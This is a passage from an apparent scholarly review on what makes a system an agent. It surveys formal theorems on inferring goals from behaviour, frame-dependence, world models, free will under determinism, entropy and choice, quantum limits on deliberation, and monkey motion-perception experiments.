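Ohmura and colleagues propose a mechanism with two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities, such as the connection strengths between neurons. These determine certain higher-level functions, which therefore supervene on them. Ohmura and colleagues hold that the functions have no effects of their own if the lower level develops entirely by its own law. This claim is close to Kim's exclusion argument, and philosophers who think of causes as difference-makers would dispute it.

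To give the higher level something to do, they add a list of symbols that selects an equation for the functions to satisfy. Leaving out inputs from the surroundings, the model is

x(t + 1) = p(x(t), error(t))

c(t + 1) = P(c(t))

where x is the lower-level state, c is the list, and the error measures how far the functions are from satisfying the equation that c selects. For example, suppose that function X adds x₁ to any number and function Y adds x₂. If the equation is "X = Y", feedback adjusts the two quantities until they are equal. If the list changes so that the equation becomes "X applied twice = Y", feedback adjusts them until x₂ is double x₁. The change in the list comes first and the lower level follows, which Ohmura and colleagues call supervenient causation. They identify the law P that changes the list with the "I" that initiates actions.

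The model shows how one part of a system could set goals while another pursues them, but it doesn't answer the exclusion argument. If physicalism is true, the list must be stored in some physical state, perhaps in other neurons. That state changes by physical laws and affects the rest of the brain, so Kim could say that the physical state does all the causing. Ohmura and colleagues reply that a physical system can be causally closed even if its lower level isn't. This is correct, but only because their lower level leaves out whatever physically stores the list.

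They say their model meets the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but they understand individuality differently. They draw the main boundary between the two levels inside the agent, not between its body and its surroundings, and nothing in the model has to maintain itself. They concede that they don't yet know how a system could determine meaningful goals internally, or how an experimenter could intervene on such a list in a real brain. Their equations also allow P to be as simple as a timer that steps through a fixed list of equations. Such a timer would have its own law and make the lower level follow, but few people would say it determined its own goals.

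## Theorems on what behaviour does and does not reveal

A formal criterion for agency is useless if every object meets it under some description. Hilary Putnam raised this problem for computation in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states by fixed rules. An open system is roughly one that can exchange matter and energy with its surroundings. *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind*, in CMS Notes, gives the example of a granite rock, which erodes and absorbs heat from the sun.

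A rock is always changing slightly, so its exact physical state differs from one second to the next. Suppose it passes through states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ while an automaton goes through A, B, A, B. We can define

A = p₁ or p₃

B = p₂ or p₄

and the rock then goes through A, B, A, B too. With a longer list of definitions, the same rock would implement a chess program. Searle's claim about the wall is similar, and Schweizer and Jablonski (2013), in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, treat the two as one view, on which virtually any physical system can be interpreted as running virtually any computation.

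Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing an automaton requires much more than this. The definitions of A and B are arbitrary lists that cover only what happened, but an automaton's rules also determine what it would have done with other inputs. In the device that hails taxis, for example, the arm would have stayed down if the first wire had carried 7 volts. The rock's list doesn't cover what it would have done if the afternoon had been cloudy, and there is no reason to expect that it would have followed the chess program's rules.

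Mark Bishop answered with a weaker claim. His *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) argues that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the series of states the automaton actually goes through. This could be a problem for anyone who thinks going through the right states is enough for experience. It is less of a problem for accounts of agency, because whether something is an agent seems to depend on what it would do in other circumstances, for example if a window opened or a taxi failed to stop.

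### Three explanations of one choice

Chalmers's requirement restricts which programs a system runs, but it doesn't reveal the system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The observer has to work out the reward function and the planner from the policy alone.

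Suppose that a woman always chooses tea over coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Tea |

On the first description, she likes tea and gets what she likes. On the second, she dislikes it and reliably does what is worst for her. On the third, she doesn't care. Any other reward function would also fit, because a planner can ignore the rewards and still produce her policy. Watching her for longer can't help, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

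Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. Observers can also resolve some of the ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational agent in many environments. The problem here arises because the agent may be irrational.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning the first description into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The third description does even better. Take the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits the woman's policy, whatever it is, and let K be its length in bits. A program can run that pair to get the policy, then output a planner that always follows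 the policy, together with a reward of zero. The extra instructions need some small number of bits, c, so

length of the indifferent description ≤ K + c

and no description that fits is much shorter. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change this.

They also argue that the description most people would accept is more complex than the indifferent one, because it would have to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular verdict on someone's rationality therefore seems to contain information that isn't in her behaviour. This is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They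 do prove that, in any programming language that can express the few operations involved briefly, simplicity doesn't favour the right answer over its opposite.

A functionalist might dismiss the second description of the woman as a mistake about words. If wanting something just is being in a state that tends to bring it about, nobody can systematically pursue what she wants least. This seems right for the tea, and for a thermostat described as wanting to avoid 20 °C but always failing. But the reply depends on adding a rule that connects wants to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observers need such rules, which they call normative assumptions. The rule also has to allow for failure. When a smoker lights a cigarette, she may want to smoke, or she may want to stop and lack the willpower. If we always inferred her wants directly from her behaviour, we would rule out the second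 possibility.

Looking inside the system may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a pair of tens in his hand would beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. If she judges his hand by the odds, she expects to win and seems to want the money. If she judges it by his confidence, she expects to lose, and perhaps calls because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him. She makes the same choice either way, but by different steps, and someone who could read those steps would see whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. To read them, we would have to know which of her internal states are about the cards and which are about Bob, and that requires a theory of content. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies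 on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wants.

### Environments made to fit

Alice's goal is hard to identify because her beliefs are uncertain too. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let goals and beliefs vary together. They set aside whether a thermostat is a true agent, and ask only when it behaves as if it were one. Their method has four steps:

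1. Describe the system by its policy, including how it would respond to any series of inputs.
2. Imagine an environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings.
3. Add a success signal, which may occur at any moment and which the system cannot detect.
4. Check whether any other policy would make success more likely to occur at least once.

If none would, the system acts as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that kind of success. The environment need not resemble the real one. For example, a broken thermostat that never turns the heater off behaves as if it thought the room was always cold.

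Every system behaves optimally in some imagined environment, because we can imagine one where the chance of success is the same whatever the system does. Even a rock does as well as possible there. McGregor and colleagues call such descriptions trivial. A stricter test is whether the system's policy is the only best one in some environment, since knowing the goal and beliefs would then be enough to predict the behaviour. But the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history.

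The proof has two halves. For any deterministic policy, imagine an environment in which a single departure from it permanently destroys all hope of success. The policy is then the only best one. A rock that rolls down a hill could be described as convinced that it must roll exactly as it does or lose everything. For the other half, suppose that a system turns left with probability a and right otherwise, and that success has probability L after a left turn and R after a right turn. Its chance of success is

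aL + (1 − a)R

which is an average of L and R, so it can't be higher than both. Always turning one way would do at least as well, and the random policy is never the only best one.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the full proofs. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that observers can distinguish agents from other systems by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. This is a serious problem for any test that counts a system as an agent if its behaviour fits even one goal. It is less serious for the comparison that Orseau and colleagues proposed, because an observer can give very little weight to a goal whose description merely lists everything the rock does. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet determine which descriptions are better than others, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on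 what a system can compute or remember.

Such limits change the result. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit, but the exits look identical and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit, and if he never leaves, he misses both. If he leaves each time with probability q, he succeeds with probability (1 − q)q, which is highest when q is ½. The only optimal driver without memory is therefore not deterministic, since he tosses a fair coin at each exit.

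Another of their theorems concerns how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose that a system's first move succeeds 90% of the time and takes it to room X, and otherwise takes it to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing a red button brings another success in X, and pressing a blue one brings a first success in Y. Someone who updated on the sensor readings alone would be 90% sure that the system was in X. But the system should press blue, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing left to gain. It therefore acts as if it were certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system that is optimal for one environment stays optimal over time if we update the environment on its actions and readings and also suppose that it hasn't succeeded yet. If we instead stipulate that only a first success counts, we can update on the actions and readings alone. The behaviour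 fits both descriptions, so it doesn't determine what the system believes about the room.

Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo also interpret a system's internal states. A theorist assigns a belief to each state. The assignment must be consistent, meaning that when an input moves the system from one state to another, the second state's belief is what Bayes' rule yields from the first belief and that input. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor first applied this approach to beliefs alone. Biehl and Virgo then added a goal, and required the system's actions to be the best ones for that goal, given its beliefs.

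For example, suppose a device has a counter that goes up by one when it detects a red ball and down by one when it detects a blue ball. A theorist might interpret the counter as a belief about whether the balls come from an urn that is two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Starting from even odds, each red ball doubles the odds of the red urn and each blue ball halves them, so a reading of d must mean odds of 2ᵈ to 1. A counter that went up with every ball would not fit this interpretation, even if the device's behaviour never revealed the difference. Internal states therefore rule out some descriptions that behaviour allows. But they don't leave only one, because the same counter also fits a choice between urns that are three-quarters red and three-quarters blue, with a reading of d meaning odds of 3ᵈ to 1.

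### Whether agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise from results of this kind, arguing that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but separate having a goal from adapting behaviour to it, which makes four conditions. A frame contains a choice for each condition.

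An agent must be an individual, so we have to choose its boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may be using it as part of the body or examining it as an object. When a neural network controls a robot, we could count the whole network as the agent, or we could count only the last few layers and treat the earlier layers as part of what supplies the agent's inputs. The choice of boundary can change quantities such as the best available policy.

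An agent must also be the source of what it does, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wrecking ball is not when it knocks down a wall. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on the method of Kenton and colleagues, which can find an agent in a situation described with one set of variables but none in the same situation described with another.

For goals, they cite the ambiguity about rewards. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss this as meaningless, we need a principle, such as counting only goals that help with prediction. They hold that we can't get this principle from the behaviour itself.

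Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it always follows the same rule, so it adapts only if a change in output counts.

Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical. They define reference frames only informally and leave a proof to future work. Their argument is strongest for goals and adaptation, where theorems support it. It is weaker for boundaries, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to set its own boundary, as a cell does. An observer can draw a line elsewhere, but that doesn't show that the cell's own boundary is arbitrary. Being able to choose among several frames also doesn't make them equally good, and the rock may fail to qualify as an agent in every frame that anyone has a reason to use.

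Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of perspective instead of the system, and conclude that agency could then no longer be objective. That doesn't quite follow. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone can agree how fast it is moving relative to the platform. Similarly, people could agree that a thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in another. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency.

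Kagan and colleagues propose an objective requirement: a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it transforms information. This rules out simple reflexes, as well as filters that always treat a signal the same way, even if they have some memory. But the requirement seems to bring back the choice of frame, because a system whose rule changes can also be described as following one longer rule throughout, as with the mouse on the icy floor. Kagan and colleagues could reply that one part of the system stores the rule and another stores what the system has received, but they would then need to explain what makes a part the one that stores the rule.

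### What a capable system must contain

Other theorems start from what a system can achieve and show what information it must contain. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem shows much less, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains. It shows that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator's action is a fixed function of the state of the system it regulates. A device that did the same thing in every state could meet this condition, though it would hardly be a model of the system.

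Richens and colleagues prove a clearer result. They consider a system that receives a goal and then acts. A goal may consist of several steps in order, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to a charger, and may offer alternatives. The system is competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show that anyone who knows how such a system responds to different goals can calculate how likely each action is to have each result. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

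√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose that a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. Someone gives it the goal of pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot shows by its actions which alternative it is pursuing. If r is 20, a perfect robot pursues "more than 20", and if r is 90, it pursues "at most 90". As r increases, it switches when r reaches 70, which reveals that the door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because otherwise it would fail too often.

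| Longest goal (n) | Shortfall allowed (δ) | Largest error when P = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10% | 0.23 |
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.07 |
| 100 steps | 50% | 0.09 |

Behaviour on long goals therefore reveals a good deal even about a system that often fails, but behaviour on short goals may reveal nothing. Richens and colleagues also prove that a system can be perfect at goals that its first action settles immediately, even if its policy places no limit on these probabilities. For such goals, the system needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

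The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the system can observe it completely and can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that there are at least two actions. No organism lives in an environment like that, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what would follow if part of the environment were hidden. The requirement that the system be competent at every goal seems less essential. Richens and colleagues trained programs in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every program failed completely at some goals, but the probabilities the researchers calculated from its choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the programs learned to handle longer goals.

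An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proves that a system that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. Suppose a doctor uses patients' temperatures to judge whether they have an infection, then moves to a ward where everyone has taken a drug that lowers fever. If she knows that infections cause fevers, she will stop treating a normal temperature as a sign that a patient has no infection. If fevers caused infections, the drug would prevent infections and a normal temperature would still be reassuring. Both hypotheses can fit the records from her old ward equally well, so she can't make good decisions in both wards by relying on correlations alone.

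In the idealised version of this theorem, the system always makes the best decision, and its decisions reveal every cause and probability that bears on how well it does. If it makes small mistakes, the errors in what we can recover grow in proportion, and weak causes may not show up at all. The assumptions are again demanding:

- The system has to cope with every change of a certain kind to every variable in its environment, though it may be told what has changed.
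- Its decision must not affect the variables that determine how good the decision is, as when the doctor only makes a diagnosis.
- Which decision is best must depend on the environment.
- The result holds for almost all environments, but there are rare, finely balanced exceptions.

No actual doctor copes with every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect that a doctor who copes with only some changes would still need some causal knowledge, but they don't prove it.

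These results avoid the ambiguity about rewards because they assume nothing about what a system wants. The robot counts as competent if the door opens as often as its instructions require, and we can check this without deciding whether it wants to open doors. The results still depend on the choice of frame, since someone has to specify the states and actions first. Neither theorem covers the thermostat, because it has one simple job and fails at it when someone swaps the heater for a cooler.

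The theorems also use "world-model" in a weak sense. Richens and colleagues prove that a system's policy contains enough information to predict the results of its actions, but they state that this doesn't show the system uses the information to plan. Block's table-driven robot would satisfy the 2025 theorem if its table covered enough goals. An observer could work out from the entries how often the door opens, though the robot never uses that number. No real body could hold such a table, so a real system with the same abilities has to store the information more compactly. The theorem sets a minimum on how much the system must have learned about its environment, but it doesn't specify how that information is stored.

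## Physical theory of systems that choose

Theorems about capable systems assume that a system has several actions open to it, but it is not obvious how a physical system could. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic, so that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every later time. If a woman hails a taxi, the laws and the state of the universe long before her birth together imply that she would. *Can Physics Make Us Free?* (2017) sets out the consequence argument, which starts from this point. If she could have walked home instead, she could have made either the laws or the distant past different, which nobody can do. So it seems that she could not have walked home.

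Quantum randomness would not solve the problem, because if her arm had gone up at random, she would not have chosen to raise it. Quantum physics may also be deterministic, since some interpretations add hidden variables that fix every outcome.

### Options at a coarser level

List answers that physicists and psychologists describe the same woman at different levels of detail, and that she can have options in the psychologist's description even if she has none in the physicist's. The table is a smaller version of a model he uses. Each microstate is a complete physical description of a person and her surroundings.

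| Microstate | Next microstate | Coarse state | Next coarse state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Deciding how to get home | Hailing a taxi |
| 2 | 6 | Deciding how to get home | Hailing a taxi |
| 3 | 7 | Deciding how to get home | Walking |
| 4 | 8 | Asleep on a bench | Asleep on a bench |

Every microstate has exactly one successor, so the physics is deterministic. But the coarse state "deciding how to get home" covers three microstates that don't all lead to the same coarse state, so it has two possible successors, while "asleep on a bench" has one. Each microstate still fixes which coarse state the system is in. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

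The biologist Jerry Coyne objects in *Once more* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that a person is in only one physical state at a time. If the woman is in microstate 1, she will hail a taxi, and it makes no difference that someone in microstate 3 would fit the same description. Coyne's own example is a robber with his finger on the trigger. What he does next depends on the particles in his brain and his surroundings at that instant, however they came to be arranged that way. On this view, the branching in the table appears only because we don't know the microstate.

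List replies that whether a level is deterministic depends only on the states at that level. Adding that the microstate fixes the outcome only repeats that the physics is deterministic, which he had already assumed. He also argues that the sciences of human behaviour operate at the coarse level. Economists, for example, explain choices with decision trees that have several branches. He thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories can't do without, as physicists believe in electrons, unless it conflicts with the rest of science. He accepts that a successful deterministic theory of psychology would refute his view.

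Gideon Rosen has asked whether these sciences need only the options that people think they have. List points out that decision theorists distinguish the options someone considers from those available to her. The woman may have forgotten, for instance, that she could take a night bus. But an economist who calls the bus available may mean only that she would catch it if she chose to, and that could be true even if something determines her choice. List thinks this reading weakens the idea of an option too much.

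Coyne and List could agree about every row of the table and still disagree about whether "she could have walked" is a claim about her microstate or her coarse state. List's reading is consistent, so determinism in physics doesn't rule out options as psychologists describe them. However, the options then depend on how detailed the psychology is. Suppose the woman has tired legs in microstates 1 and 2 but not in 3. A psychologist who took account of tiredness would split the coarse state in two, and each half would have only one successor. List can say that the best theory of human behaviour determines the right level of detail, but nobody yet knows how many options that theory would leave.

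Branching is also not enough for choice, since a spinning coin, described coarsely, can land heads or tails without choosing either. List therefore requires that the agent endorse what she does and that her intention make the difference to whether she does it. Alfred Mele objects that if the same psychological state could have led to either action, which one she takes seems to be a matter of luck. List answers that she can hail a taxi because she endorses doing so, even if she could have walked instead. This explains why the action is hers once she has formed the intention. It less clearly explains why she formed the intention to hail a taxi rather than to walk, since her earlier state allowed both.

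### Predictions that defeat themselves

Some philosophers have looked for a kind of openness in the limits on what agents can know about their own choices. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone tells the box that it will flash green, it flashes red, and the reverse. Call red 0 and green 1. When the box receives the prediction x, it outputs

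1 − x

so the prediction is correct only if x = 1 − x. That requires x to be ½, and the box has no such light. Knowing more about the past or calculating faster doesn't help a predictor who has to reveal the answer. A predictor who keeps quiet can get it right. If the box instead did whatever it was told it would do, both predictions would come true, and the predictor could pick either.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied a similar idea to people in the 1960s. Suppose a scientist predicts a woman's choice from the state of her brain and tells her. If she believes the prediction, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist started from. The scientist might allow for that change in advance, but if the woman is contrary enough, no prediction will remain correct after she hears it.

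In Jessica Taylor's version, someone tells an agent, "You will do what the function f computes." The agent computes f, gets "raise your arm", and keeps its arm down. So no such statement can hold as a law for an agent that can compute f before it acts.

An agent can't find out in advance what it will do by simulating its own program. Suppose the agent runs on a computer C and has to act at step 1,000. It would have to work through C's first 1,000 steps on C itself, and step 1,000 would have passed by the time it finished. A faster computer could simulate C in time, but it would have to feed its answer into C, and what C did next would then depend on that answer, as with the box.

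None of this counts against determinism, which implies that the laws and the state of the world fix what the agent does, but not that the agent can learn the result beforehand. The box can be a simple deterministic circuit, and C follows its program even when it acts contrary to a prediction.

Ismael also argues that nothing inside the universe could collect enough information to predict everything. Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, so what happens here one second from now may depend on a flash of light that is now 200,000 km away, which nobody here can have detected yet. In relativity, the events that have had time to affect a place therefore never include everything that determines what will happen there later. But Ismael accepts that in theories such as electromagnetism, the complete state across all of space does determine what will happen. Her argument limits what predictors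 can know but doesn't rule out that form of determinism.

Many people worry that determinism would mean their actions are controlled, whether or not anyone could predict them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* compares this worry to the fear of being a marionette. Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, recounts Ismael's reply that the laws of nature are patterns to which people's actions contribute, not rails that force them along. *Can Physics Make Us Free?* objects that she explains how decisions can have effects, but not whether people are free to decide otherwise. It adds that she seems simply to accept what the consequence argument treats as absurd, that people have some influence over the laws or the past.

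This is a fair objection to freedom, but a weaker one to agency. A system can compare several actions and do the one that best serves its goal even if the comparison could have had only one result. It doesn't have that result until it works out what would follow from each action, so in that sense it has options even in a deterministic world.

### Why choices affect only the future

List's model doesn't explain why options lie in the future. We could just as easily group microstates so that a coarse state had two possible pasts. The basic laws of physics don't help, because they work equally well in both directions of time. When one ball hits another, we say the collision changed how the second ball moved afterwards. But the same collision run backwards would obey the same laws, so we could equally say the collision changed how the ball moved before.

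Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that agency points towards the future because entropy was low in the distant past and has been rising since, and that nothing else in physics could give it this direction. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a coarse description of a system.

Rovelli holds that to treat something as an agent is to ignore some of the physical links that lead up to what it does. Someone studying how a gas heats up when compressed may not care whether a person pushed a piston or the wind drove the gas down a mountainside. For that purpose, the person and the wind are both agents. Rovelli is more interested in what he calls independent agents, whose internal workings are too complicated for us to reconstruct, such as a man deciding whether to open a door. Many microscopic histories fit a coarse description of the man, and they can lead to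 different actions. This is the same branching as in List's table, but Rovelli concludes that agency is always a matter of ignoring physical links, which is closer to Coyne's view of it.

To show how rising entropy could produce choices, Rovelli describes a hot object, which stands for the agent, and N colder objects, which stand for the world:

1. The cold objects start with equal energy.
2. The hot object briefly interacts with one of them, and an amount of heat Q passes to it.
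3. For a while that object has more energy than the others, which records where the heat went.
4. The heat spreads among the cold objects, and the process can start again.

Picking one object out of N generates log₂ N bits of information. If the hot object is at temperature Tₐ and the cold ones are at T_w, the entropy rises by

ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/Tₐ

Rovelli argues that the information has to come from somewhere, and that the rise in entropy must pay for it:

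log₂ N < ΔS/k

where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the temperatures are equal, ΔS is zero and there can be no choice. If the agent is at 310 K, about body temperature, and the world is at 300 K, a choice between two alternatives requires a transfer of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A person at rest gives off roughly 100 joules every second, so this limit hardly constrains people.

The process has a direction because heat is much more likely to flow from hot to cold than back again. The record therefore appears after the interaction. Memory works similarly, except that the world leaves a trace on the system rather than the system on the world. Rovelli returns to this idea in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), where he holds that memory, agency and choice all involve energy passing from large-scale variables to microscopic ones.

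This plausibly explains why choices affect only the future, but it doesn't explain what an agent is. A hot stone that rolls against one of several cold stones fits the model, although it has no goal and uses no information. The model also contains nothing that would make the hot object pick one cold object for a reason.

Rovelli says that a computer playing chess chooses its move by rules, so a coarse description already determines the move and the choice produces no entropy. (A real computer gives off heat, but someone who knew the rules and the position would learn nothing new from the move.) The same would apply to a woman whose values and beliefs fully determined that she would hail a taxi. The limit on N therefore applies only to what an agent's reasons leave undetermined, so Rovelli's model explains less of an action the more fully the agent's reasons explain it.

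### Whether a purely quantum system could choose

Rovelli frames his argument in classical terms and thinks that quantum theory changes nothing important. Other theorists have given quantum processes a central part in free will or consciousness. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask whether a system that relied on such processes alone could be an agent at all. They require an agent to do three things:

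1. build a world-model;
2. use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions;
3. reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Exercise is worth +5 to her and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is

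(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

If she cares only about those things, the bus is worth 0, because it involves neither exercise nor getting wet. She should take the bus.

To do this, she has to use the same information about her situation more than once, first to imagine walking and then to imagine taking the bus. Adlam and colleagues treat this reuse as copying. People rarely notice it, because a brain or an ordinary computer can read a stored number repeatedly. But if a system uses a quantum state in one calculation, it can't use that state in another without undoing the first calculation, which erases the result.

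The simplest quantum system is a qubit. Its state can be |0⟩, |1⟩ or a combination of the two,

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where |a|² is the probability that a measurement would give 0 and |b|² the probability that it would give 1. As long as nothing measures or disturbs the qubit, it changes linearly. This means that whatever a process does to a combination is the same combination of what it does to |0⟩ and |1⟩ separately.

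It follows that no machine can copy every unknown state. Suppose that a machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩, as a copier should. By linearity, it turns the combination into

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two separate copies of the combination would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are the same only if a or b is zero. The machine can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩, but not a mixture of them.

An agent needs to build a model of the world and use it to evaluate possible actions. The no-cloning theorem prevents a purely quantum system from doing either. The system can't copy unknown states from its surroundings into a model. It could take a state out of its surroundings and store it, but the model would then describe something that was no longer there to act on. The system also can't evaluate different actions, because it would need a copy of its model for each one.

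Rough copies don't help much. The best process that works equally well for every state makes M copies from one original, each with a fidelity of

(2M + 1)/(3M)

where fidelity is the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. Two copies have a fidelity of about 0.83 and ten have 0.70. As the number of copies grows, the fidelity falls towards 0.67, while a state picked at random would score 0.5 on average. The more actions the agent considers, the worse its information about each of them becomes.

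Adlam and colleagues then suppose the surroundings happen to contain as many identical copies of the unknown state as the agent needs. The agent can now meet the first two requirements, but linearity still blocks the third. Suppose its goal is to bring a qubit to |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries each action on a separate copy and uses the results to control which action it takes on a third copy. If the unknown state is |1⟩, only the flip produces |0⟩, so the agent flips the third copy and succeeds.

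But suppose the state has a 75% probability of giving 0. The better action is to leave the qubit alone, which keeps that probability at 75%. Each trial now ends in a combination of success and failure, so by linearity the agent carries out a combination of its responses to every possible pair of results. In the circuit Adlam and colleagues describe, this leaves the third copy with only a 62.5% probability of giving 0, which is worse than if the agent had not deliberated and had left the qubit alone.

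Adlam and colleagues tested four such circuits on 26 states and found an average fidelity of about two thirds. When the circuits had perfect copies, one that tried only one action did as well on average as one that compared two. They say better circuits may exist. Their proof shows only that no circuit can pick the best action for every unknown state.

The obstacle disappears if the agent knows in advance that every state it meets will be either |0⟩ or |1⟩, because it can then copy the states perfectly and always choose the right action. Ordinary surroundings are like this because of decoherence, in which contact with many other particles makes large objects settle into a stable set of distinguishable states. The result therefore allows agents to be made of quantum parts, but some of what they do must be classical in the sense that they can copy information reliably.

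This creates a difficulty for quantum theories of free will. Robert Kane holds that people form their own characters through hard choices, as when someone is torn between duty and self-interest, and that quantum randomness helps settle the conflict. His theory involves collapse, the sudden random change that quantum states undergo in some interpretations, so a result about systems without collapse doesn't refute it. Collapse could also happen after the person has compared the options, but Kane thinks randomness is at work throughout the effort to decide. Adlam and colleagues leave it as an open challenge to explain how someone already in a quantum combination of intending A and intending B could stop to consider C, which would require a new world-model.

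They raise a similar dilemma for the theory of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, who connect consciousness with quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells. If nothing in the quantum system specifies which set of states encodes its information, the system can't copy that information to deliberate. If something does specify it, the system can deliberate just as a classical system would, and the quantum processes seem unnecessary. Defenders could reply that quantum processes explain experience while classical ones carry out deliberation, but they would then have to explain how experience can affect deliberation.

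This argument depends on a strict definition of an agent as a system that compares the results of different actions. A thermostat responds to the temperature without making such a comparison, and a bacterium may respond to sugar in the same way. A system that gives a single fixed response to each input needs no copies, so Adlam and colleagues accept that a purely quantum system could do this. They say they chose the stricter definition because it describes how people deliberate, and because quantum theories of free will are about deliberation.

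Adlam and colleagues also argue that any system that copes with a complex environment must in effect model it, citing theorems by Richens and colleagues. But those theorems don't show that a capable system plans with its world-model, so they don't show that it has to copy that model. Adlam and colleagues' other reason is that a table of responses, like the one in Block's robot, would be impossibly large, but that is a practical limit, not a law of quantum physics.

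The third requirement is strict too. Adlam and colleagues allow that people sometimes fail to choose the best action, but they deny agency to a circuit that achieves its target about two thirds of the time, because it never settles on a single action. Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees could call the circuit a poor agent.

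## Experiments on brains making decisions

Neuroscientists can record brain activity while people and animals make choices, and can sometimes change a choice by changing that activity. They best understand the judgements an animal makes about what it sees.

### Judging which way dots move

In one well-known task, a monkey watches a patch of flickering dots. Most appear at random places, but some move together in one of two opposite directions. After a second or two the patch disappears and two lights come on. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of the lights, and gets a drink if it is right. The task is harder when fewer dots move together.

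Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, used this task to study MT, an area of the visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons prefer a direction, meaning that they fire more when things move that way. They first asked how well an observer could do the task by comparing one neuron's firing with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction but was otherwise identical. In one session, this observer would have been right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to be right as often. For about three quarters of the 60 neurons tested, the percentage the observer needed was within a factor of two of the monkey's. A single neuron can therefore carry enough information for the judgement, though this doesn't show that the monkey uses it.

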